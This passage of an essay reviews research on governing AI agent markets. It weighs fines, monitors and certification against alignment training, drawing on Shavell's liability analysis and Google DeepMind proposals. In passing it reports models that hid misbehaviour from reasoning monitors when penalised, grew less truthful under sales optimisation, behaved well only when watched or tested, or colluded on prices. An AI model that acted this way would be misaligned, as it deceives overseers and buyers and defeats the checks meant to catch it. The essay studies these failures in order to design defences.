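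People may also take a rule as a sign of distrust. Deschamps and Pénin describe experiments by Mulder and colleagues in which sanctions led players to expect less cooperation from one another. Cooperation could fall significantly when trust had been high at the start. But a rule can also clarify what people expect of one another. Deschamps and Pénin argue that punctual parents may stop trying to be on time if they see others arrive late without consequence, so a suitable penalty can strengthen the norm of punctuality. This resembles the quasi-voluntary compliance that Ostrom found in long-lived commons.

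### Agents within a single deployment

An AI agent might react to a fine in some of these ways whether or not it has anything like a conscience. Okamoto and colleagues tested this in their purchasing experiment. Besides the prompt that required certified suppliers, they used one that only mentioned that the state had an environmental regulation. The table shows how often each of five of the twelve models chose a certified supplier, as a share of trials.

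| Model | Regulation mentioned, no fine | Regulation mentioned, small fine | Certified supplier required, small fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | 93% | 40% | 93% |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 81% | 50% | 100% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 71% | 20% | 88% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 60% | 8% | 100% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 40% | 10% | 34% |

When the prompt only mentioned the regulation, adding a small fine reduced compliance in half of the twelve models, by 30 to 53 percentage points. An explicit requirement to comply prevented this drop in most of them, though not in Gemini. Each compliance rate comes from at most 25 trials, but the drops are too large to dismiss as noise.

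Okamoto and colleagues conclude that the fine turned a prohibition into a calculation of costs and benefits. But the sentence introducing the small fine also said that an audit was unlikely. As with the late parents, the models may have responded to news that breaking the rule was fairly safe, rather than to the fine itself. A cleaner test would state the chance of an audit and the fine separately. News of enforcement could also help, since Grok's compliance under the small fine rose from 8% to 92% when the prompt said that a similar company had been fined. This could be due to deterrence, a stronger norm or both.

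Unlike a parent, an agent with no memory between conversations can't carry the effect of a fine into the next one, so the developer can remove the effect by deleting the sentence about the fine. The owner can also be fined without the agent being told. Okamoto and colleagues recommend leaving the size of the penalty out of the prompt for models that react badly to it. Some agents in POLIS treated the visible cap as a suggested amount, which is another reason to choose carefully what agents see.

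There is little reason to assume that models have the human motives that a fine can displace. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) reports that models did not reliably write better essays, grant abstracts or translations in return for outcomes they appeared to prefer, but did improve when urged to try harder. *Motivation in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that encouraging prompts raised models' self-reported motivation, whether the prompts appealed to the task itself or to outside incentives, and that this motivation was strongly correlated with performance. Testing for crowding-out would require combining the two appeals to see whether adding the incentive weakened the appeal to the task.

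### What training could change

Training can make the effects of a rule last, because it changes the model. In *Altared Environments*, an experiment from 2024, sixteen simple agents learned by trial and error to grow and eat berries. Berries ripened fastest when nearly all were the same colour, but planting earned nothing, so each agent preferred to let others do it. Half the agents preferred red berries and half green. Agents could also "zap" one another, which took 10 points from the target.

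With no rule about whom to zap, the agents never settled on a colour to plant. In a second version, a hidden rule gave an agent a net 10 points for zapping anyone who hadn't planted red, and took away 10 for zapping anyone who had. A third version added an altar in the middle of the map that displayed the approved colour. Both of these versions led to fields that were more than 95% red, but agents with the altar earned more points from berries, after subtracting the points they lost by being zapped. They also kept punishing agents that didn't plant, while agents under the hidden rule largely stopped.

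A visible source of rules therefore helped agents learn what to enforce. But the environment was still rewarding them for punishing, so we don't know whether they had acquired any restraint of their own. To find out, the experimenters would have had to stop these rewards and the zapping and see whether the agents kept planting red.

Brennan, Lo and Zhao (2026), in *Alignment by Socialization*, examine how restraint might persist after such a change. In their model, many copies of an agent each choose between completing a task and obeying a rule of conduct. The environment then rewards the same one of these choices for every copy. Copies that made that choice reproduce, and the rest disappear.

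Suppose the environment rewards the task 80% of the time and conduct the other 20%. A population that always does the task dies out the first time the environment rewards conduct. If a share f of the copies does the task, long-run growth depends on 0.8 log f + 0.2 log(1 − f), which is highest when f = 0.8. Selection therefore favours a population in which a fifth of the copies hold back, even though any single copy would be more likely to be rewarded if it always did the task.

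How often the environment must reward good conduct depends on how harshly it treats violations. If copies that break the rule still leave a tenth of the usual number of successors, the share of copies that hold back falls from 20% to 11%. If they leave a fifth, restraint disappears. In general, when copies that wrongly hold back leave no successors, restraint survives only if the fraction of the time that the environment rewards good conduct is greater than the fraction of the usual successors that violators leave. If customers judge each copy independently, the condition is stricter, and restraint survives only if they reward good conduct at least half the time.

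Brennan and colleagues also consider an agent that learns by counting which choice the environment has rewarded. After h occasions that rewarded conduct, followed by n that rewarded the task, it does the task, and so breaks the rule, with probability (1 + n)/(2 + h + n). If h is 1,000, the agent breaks the rule half the time only after another 1,000 occasions. But it is more likely than not to have broken the rule at least once after 37 of them, or after four if 100 copies act on each occasion. An agent that moves a tenth of the way toward each new result changes much faster. However many times conduct was rewarded before, it breaks the rule at least half the time after seven results in a row that reward the task.

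Small neural networks behaved in similar ways. Brennan and colleagues trained them first on rewards standing in for human judgement, then in a "sandbox" that rewarded only the task. They measured how often the networks broke the rule in situations where humans would never reward doing the task. A network that predicted which choice would be rewarded, and kept practising on its whole history, broke the rule with probability 0.12 after about 21 sandbox rounds per situation. The same kind of network trained only on the latest result broke it with probability above 0.97 after 3.5 rounds per situation. Networks trained to repeat their own rewarded actions kept following the rule if they also practised on their whole history. But before the sandbox, even these networks tended to break the rule when the task was worth much more than anything they had seen in training.

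In this account, outside rewards build restraint, which fades when the rewards change. The model can't produce the price effect because its agent learns only from rewards and doesn't represent what a fine means. We also don't know whether language models would behave like these small networks. Brennan and colleagues propose training an open-weight language model with human feedback and on the task alone, in both orders, but they have not run the experiment.

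### Training on an institution's sanctions

Pierucci and colleagues propose using institutions to train models, which they call reinforcement learning through institutional feedback. Developers would run groups of agents under well-designed rules and record what the agents do once the rules have made good conduct worthwhile. They would then train another model to imitate that conduct, and include information about the rules in force in the training. Pierucci and colleagues' Cournot paper also suggests using the cases, sanctions and recoveries as feedback. Both papers present this as future work.

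The proposal would turn an environment-level rule into agent-level alignment, which would be useful wherever the agent acts but the rule isn't enforced. But the model would also learn the institution's mistakes. The program in the Cournot market penalised firms for specialising, even when buyers were no worse off, so a model trained on its sanctions might learn to avoid efficient production. It might also learn to avoid getting caught. Brennan and colleagues cite an experiment by Baker and colleagues in which strong penalties for misbehaviour visible in a model's reasoning led the model to hide the misbehaviour rather than stop.

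A model trained on data that includes the rules could also learn to behave well only where it detects an institution. Developers could check for this by running the trained model in the same market without the notices, monitor or fines and measuring what buyers pay.

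## Which problems suit rules, which suit alignment, and how can they be combined?

Lawmakers face a similar choice when they try to prevent accidents. They can tell a factory in advance which precautions to take, or let it decide and make it pay for any harm it causes. Shavell (1983), in *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety*, compares these methods by asking who knows more about the risk, whether the party causing harm could pay for it or might escape being sued, and what each method costs to administer. He concludes that existing law broadly follows these tests, since it mostly leaves ordinary accidents to the courts, while regulators restrict activities that threaten health or the environment.

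### Six tests

Shavell compared two kinds of environment-level rule, so his tests need adapting before they apply to alignment. Like liability, alignment leaves the decision to whoever knows the situation best. But an aligned agent holds back even if it couldn't pay damages and nobody would catch it. The weakness of alignment is that the agent's owner may profit from removing the restraint. The list below adapts his four tests and adds two, on observing harm and on leaving.

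1. Who knows more? If the rule-maker can work out the right limit, it can impose one. If the right action depends on details only the agent sees, the agent has to use judgement.
2. Who can pay? A fine needs an owner with assets. Blocking an action doesn't, and neither does training.
3. Who might escape? Every breach that goes unnoticed weakens a sanction, but not an agent's own restraint.
4. What does administration cost? A rule-maker has to run a monitor in each setting, whereas training one model changes every copy of it. Shavell (2008), in *liability for accidents*, cites estimates that the liability system spends a dollar or more for every dollar victims receive.
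5. Can anyone observe the harm? Shavell favours liability when victims naturally see how harm came about, and regulation or taxes when the state has to go looking. If neither can see it, the agent's own restraint may be all that is left.
6. Can agents leave? A rule binds only the agents within its reach, while a trained disposition goes wherever the agent goes.

### Three cases

| | Shared computing power | Pricing by competing sellers | Persuasive marketing |
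|---|---|---|---|
| Who knows more? | The platform knows its capacity | Sellers know their costs | The seller's agent knows what it is leaving out |
| Who can pay? | Irrelevant if the server blocks requests | Established sellers usually can | Small sellers often can't |
| Who might escape? | Nobody who uses the server | Sellers that match prices without talking | Most, since each buyer loses little |
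| Cost of administration | Low | High, with an investigation for each case | Very high, with a judgement on each message |
| Can anyone observe the harm? | Yes, immediately | Prices are visible, but not how sellers set them | Rarely |
| Can agents leave? | Yes, and their load leaves too | Only by giving up those customers | Yes, to other channels |
| Main remedy | Cap | Monitoring and sanctions | The agent's honesty |

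Shared computing power is the easiest case for a rule, because the server can refuse requests beyond its capacity. But a cap doesn't settle who gets that capacity. In *Virtual Agent Economies*, a proposal from Google DeepMind, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) suggest an auction based on the philosopher Ronald Dworkin's theory of fair distribution. Each user starts with the same amount of a special currency, and the users' agents bid for computing time, data or tools. Suppose two users have 100 credits each, and one spends 80 on an urgent slot while the other spends 10 on an overnight slot. The result is fair in Dworkin's sense if neither would prefer the other's slot and remaining credits. Equal budgets stop a rich user from buying up the server, but Tomašev and colleagues concede that a more capable agent may still bid more cleverly. Alignment also helps a little, since a cap works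 better if agents request only what they need.

Pricing is harder because the rule-maker can't set the right price without knowing the sellers' costs. Alignment is also difficult because the sellers choose the agents, and an agent that serves its seller faithfully has a reason to keep prices high. Buyers can see a high price but not whether competitors agreed on it. That leaves the rule-maker to monitor sellers' conduct and penalise their owners.

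Two American states already have laws of this kind. California's AB 325, which took effect in January 2026, defines a common pricing algorithm as any method that two or more people use and that draws on competitors' data to influence prices. The law forbids using one in an agreement to restrain trade, or coercing another business into adopting a price the algorithm recommends. It also makes cases easier to start, because a complaint need not include facts tending to rule out the possibility that the firms acted independently. New York's law, which took effect in December 2025, covers only rented homes. It applies to suppliers of software that collects data from several landlords, processes it and recommends rents or lease terms, and to landlords who follow the recommendations.

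Both laws target a shared tool, which investigators can find without knowing anyone's costs. They are less suited to agents that learn to match one another's public prices, as Anthropic's agents did. Two Californian sellers running the same model might count as using a common algorithm, but an investigator or plaintiff would still have to prove an agreement or coercion.

A platform could go further than the law, because it sees every transaction. *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025), a second Google DeepMind proposal, recommends searching transaction records for price-fixing among supposedly independent agents. It also proposes that agents put up a deposit, which they would forfeit for malicious behaviour. But the monitor in the Cournot experiment penalised specialisation that could be harmless, so the platform should check that its sanctions lower what buyers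 pay.

Rules are weakest against persuasive marketing. Suppose a misleading claim leads 10,000 buyers to overpay by $2 each. Together they lose $20,000, but nobody goes to court over $2, and many never learn that the claim misled them. Shavell (1983), in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, notes that people who cause harm may escape being sued when the harm is widely dispersed or hard to trace. He was thinking of health and environmental risks, but the harm from misleading marketing is also dispersed and hard to trace. Because so few misleading claims come to light, a fine would have to be very large to deter them.

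Requiring product specifications helps prevent false claims, but not true statements that mislead. A watch described as "water-resistant to 50 metres" may have passed a laboratory test at that pressure and still be unsuitable for diving. Whether the description is deceptive depends on what the agent expects the buyer to believe, which the platform can't observe.

This makes the agent's honesty more important, but not more reliable. In most of El and Zou's tests, models trained on winning messages became less truthful despite instructions to be truthful. An owner who keeps optimising an agent for sales may therefore make it less honest.

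However, deception is much easier to measure in a test than in a market, because the tester knows the facts. A platform could give an agent a product with a known defect, have a simulated buyer ask about it, and admit only agents that answer honestly. It could repeat the test whenever an owner retrained an agent. The honesty would then come from the agent's alignment, and the platform's rule would give owners a reason to preserve it. An agent that recognised the test could still be more honest in it than in the market.

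### Why use both?

Shavell's model shows why regulation and liability, both imperfect, can work better together. A regulator who can't tell risky parties from safe ones has to set the same standard for everyone. Liability lets each party match its precautions to its own risk, but it is too weak if some parties escape it or can't pay for the harm they cause.

Suppose each agent can spend money on checking its work, and an agent that spends x has an accident with probability 1/(1 + x). An accident causes 100 in harm if the agent is low-risk and 4,900 if it is high-risk. Half the agents are low-risk and half are high-risk, and the rule-maker can't tell them apart. If h is the harm, the average cost of checks and accidents is x + h/(1 + x), which is lowest when x = √h − 1. Low-risk agents should therefore spend 9 and high-risk agents 69.

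| Policy | Low-risk agents spend | High-risk agents spend | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing, with selfish agents | 0 | 0 | 2,500 |
| Same minimum standard for all | 49 | 49 | 99 |
| Agent pays for the harm in one accident out of four | 4 | 34 | 99 |
| Minimum standard and sanction | 9 | 34 | 96.5 |
| Minimum standard, sanction and some concern for others | 9 | 48.5 | 83.2 |
| Ideal | 9 | 69 | 79 |

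A standard alone costs the same as a sanction alone, but using both together costs less. The best standard then falls from 49 to 9 because it no longer has to make high-risk agents careful. The sanction already leads them to do more than the standard requires. Shavell proves that joint use is best whenever the sanction is imperfect but not too weak. If agents paid for only one accident in six, the best policy in this example would be the standard of 49, and the sanction would add nothing.

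The same calculation can include alignment. A selfish agent that pays for one accident in four behaves as if it bore a quarter of the harm, and so does an agent that never pays but weighs harm to others a quarter as heavily as its own costs. An agent with both reasons to be careful behaves as if it bore half. In the table, this concern for others closes about three-quarters of the gap that the rules leave. The calculation assumes that the sanction doesn't displace the concern, but the evidence on crowding-out gives some reason to doubt this.

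### Two designs from Google DeepMind

*Virtual Agent Economies* relies mostly on infrastructure. Besides the auctions, Tomašev and colleagues propose signed digital credentials. For example, a marketplace could certify that a seller has completed its past transactions, and a buyer elsewhere that trusts the marketplace could verify the signature. Users would have to prove that they are unique people before receiving a budget, so that nobody could collect several budgets under different names. Agents could also use zero-knowledge proofs, a cryptographic technique, to show that they can afford a purchase without revealing how much they have.

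Oversight would have three levels. Automated overseers would enforce basic rules and flag unusual activity. Automated adjudicators could then freeze an account or transaction while they gathered evidence, and human experts would decide cases that were new, complex or especially serious. Tomašev and colleagues recommend trying all this first in contained pilots, such as managing a university campus's energy or allocating water to farms.

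Under the proposal, agents need to understand their users well enough to bid sensibly, and they still need to be aligned. A market can pay an agent for reaching a goal, but a deceptive agent may find a way to collect the payment without doing the work. For example, if a city paid agents for every tonne of emissions they reported saving, it might pay for false reports.

*Distributional AGI Safety* places more requirements on the agents themselves. It mainly addresses the risk that general intelligence could emerge from a network of narrower agents that delegate work to one another, without any developer having built or tested it as a whole. Market rules are the first layer of protection. The second is a set of entry requirements: each agent must be individually aligned, resist manipulation by other agents, stop when an authorised overseer tells it to, run inside its own restricted environment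 and keep an auditable record of its decisions. Agents would need to renew their safety certificates as tests improved.

The infrastructure ties each agent, including those created by other agents, to a verified legal owner. It can slow or halt trading when activity becomes abnormal. It also charges agents for externalities. An agent that adds text to a shared database, for example, would pay more if the text mostly repeated what was already there, since clutter makes searches slower and less accurate for everyone. Two further layers provide monitoring by people and AI systems, and outside regulation through liability, insurance and international standards.

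Tomašev and colleagues recognise that safety checks take computing power and time, so careful agents may lose business to careless ones. They hope certified agents can charge more, but buyers have little reason to pay extra to protect strangers. Making the certificate a condition of entry solves this problem inside the market, because every competitor must then run the checks.

They also want to hide exactly what triggers an intervention, because agents will learn to stay just below a known threshold. Pierucci and colleagues, whose framework builds on this proposal, instead publish their governance graph and tell firms how to recover their standing. Firms need to know what is forbidden in order to comply, but they don't need to know when they will be investigated. Much of the conflict therefore disappears if the rule-maker publishes its prohibitions and penalties but keeps secret which statistics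 it uses to choose cases for investigation.

The argument for using several layers depends on the layers failing for different reasons, as Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge. If three checks each miss 10% of harmful actions and their mistakes are unrelated, only one harmful action in a thousand gets past all three. But if the agent, the overseer and the judge all run on the same model, and that model misses the same 5% of harmful actions in every role, at least 50 in a thousand get through. Both designs use AI systems to police other AI systems, so their safety depends heavily on which models fill those roles. Neither paper tests its full design, and many of the components aren't finished yet.

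### How to test a combination

A platform that combines training with a rule needs to know how the two interact. Suppose 40% of transactions cause harm with neither remedy, and either one alone reduces this to 20%. If each halves the harm regardless of the other, both together should reduce it to 10%. If the result is still 20%, the second remedy adds nothing, and if it is 30%, one of them is undermining the other. The platform can only find this out by testing all four versions, with neither remedy, with training alone, with the rule alone, and with both.

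It should then repeat the comparison with several mixtures of models and several rules, because the safest rule in Chen's games depended on the model. Some of the agents should be dishonest, because a reporting system that works well among honest agents may fail when a few file false reports. Tomašev and colleagues also want specialised adversarial systems to attack whole groups of agents, since tests of single agents can miss failures that arise between agents.

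The platform should count attempts as well as completed harm. A good guard, like the better one in POLIS, can keep completed harm at zero however often agents attempt it. But the number of attempts indicates what would happen if the guard failed or the agents moved to a platform without one.

Ruling out rare harms takes many trials. If no harm occurs in n independent trials, we can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 3/n. Showing that the rate is below 0.1% therefore takes about 3,000 trials without a single failure. Testing each of four populations under each of five rules would take about 60,000. Simulations make it practical to run that many trials, but the results apply to a real market only as far as the simulation resembles it.

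Chen describes how to turn such tests into a decision. The designer first describes the context, which in Chen's game means the agents' resources and the target they must reach, and fixes the exact versions of the models. The designer also describes each candidate rule by how much it concentrates losses on one agent, whether it identifies that agent in advance, and whether the loss falls on the poor or the rich.

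The models then play under each rule, with limits the designer has set beforehand. A rule fails if the group collapses too often, or if agents too often sacrifice one member when the others could have met the target. It can also fail if too few agents survive or if behaviour deteriorates over repeated use. If a rule passes, the approval covers only that context and population. It comes with a list of remaining risks and warning signs to monitor, such as losses that keep falling on the same kind of agent. The designer must test again after any change to the models, the prompts, the rule or the way the system organises the agents, and must reassess the context when resources change.

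Chen also compares the models with simulated agents that cooperate but act at random 10% of the time. The comparison is useful for diagnosis but would be a poor basis for approving a system. When a randomly chosen agent faced elimination after each failed round, the simulated agents lost 79% of their members on average, because the rule turned small mistakes into eliminations. GPT-5.1 looked good by comparison, although it lost 40%. An absolute limit on losses avoids this problem. If a designer allowed average losses of at most 5%, none of Chen's five rules would pass for GPT-5.1 or Gemini 3 Pro, and the designer would have to find another rule, choose another model or not deploy the system.

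The procedure suits a company that controls every agent in a system. In an open market, new agents arrive constantly, and the tested population may be gone within weeks. An open platform could test its rules against a wide range of populations, including hostile ones, and admit only models it has tested. It would still need to watch for Chen's reasons to withdraw approval, such as hidden communication, collusion and coalitions larger than those tested.
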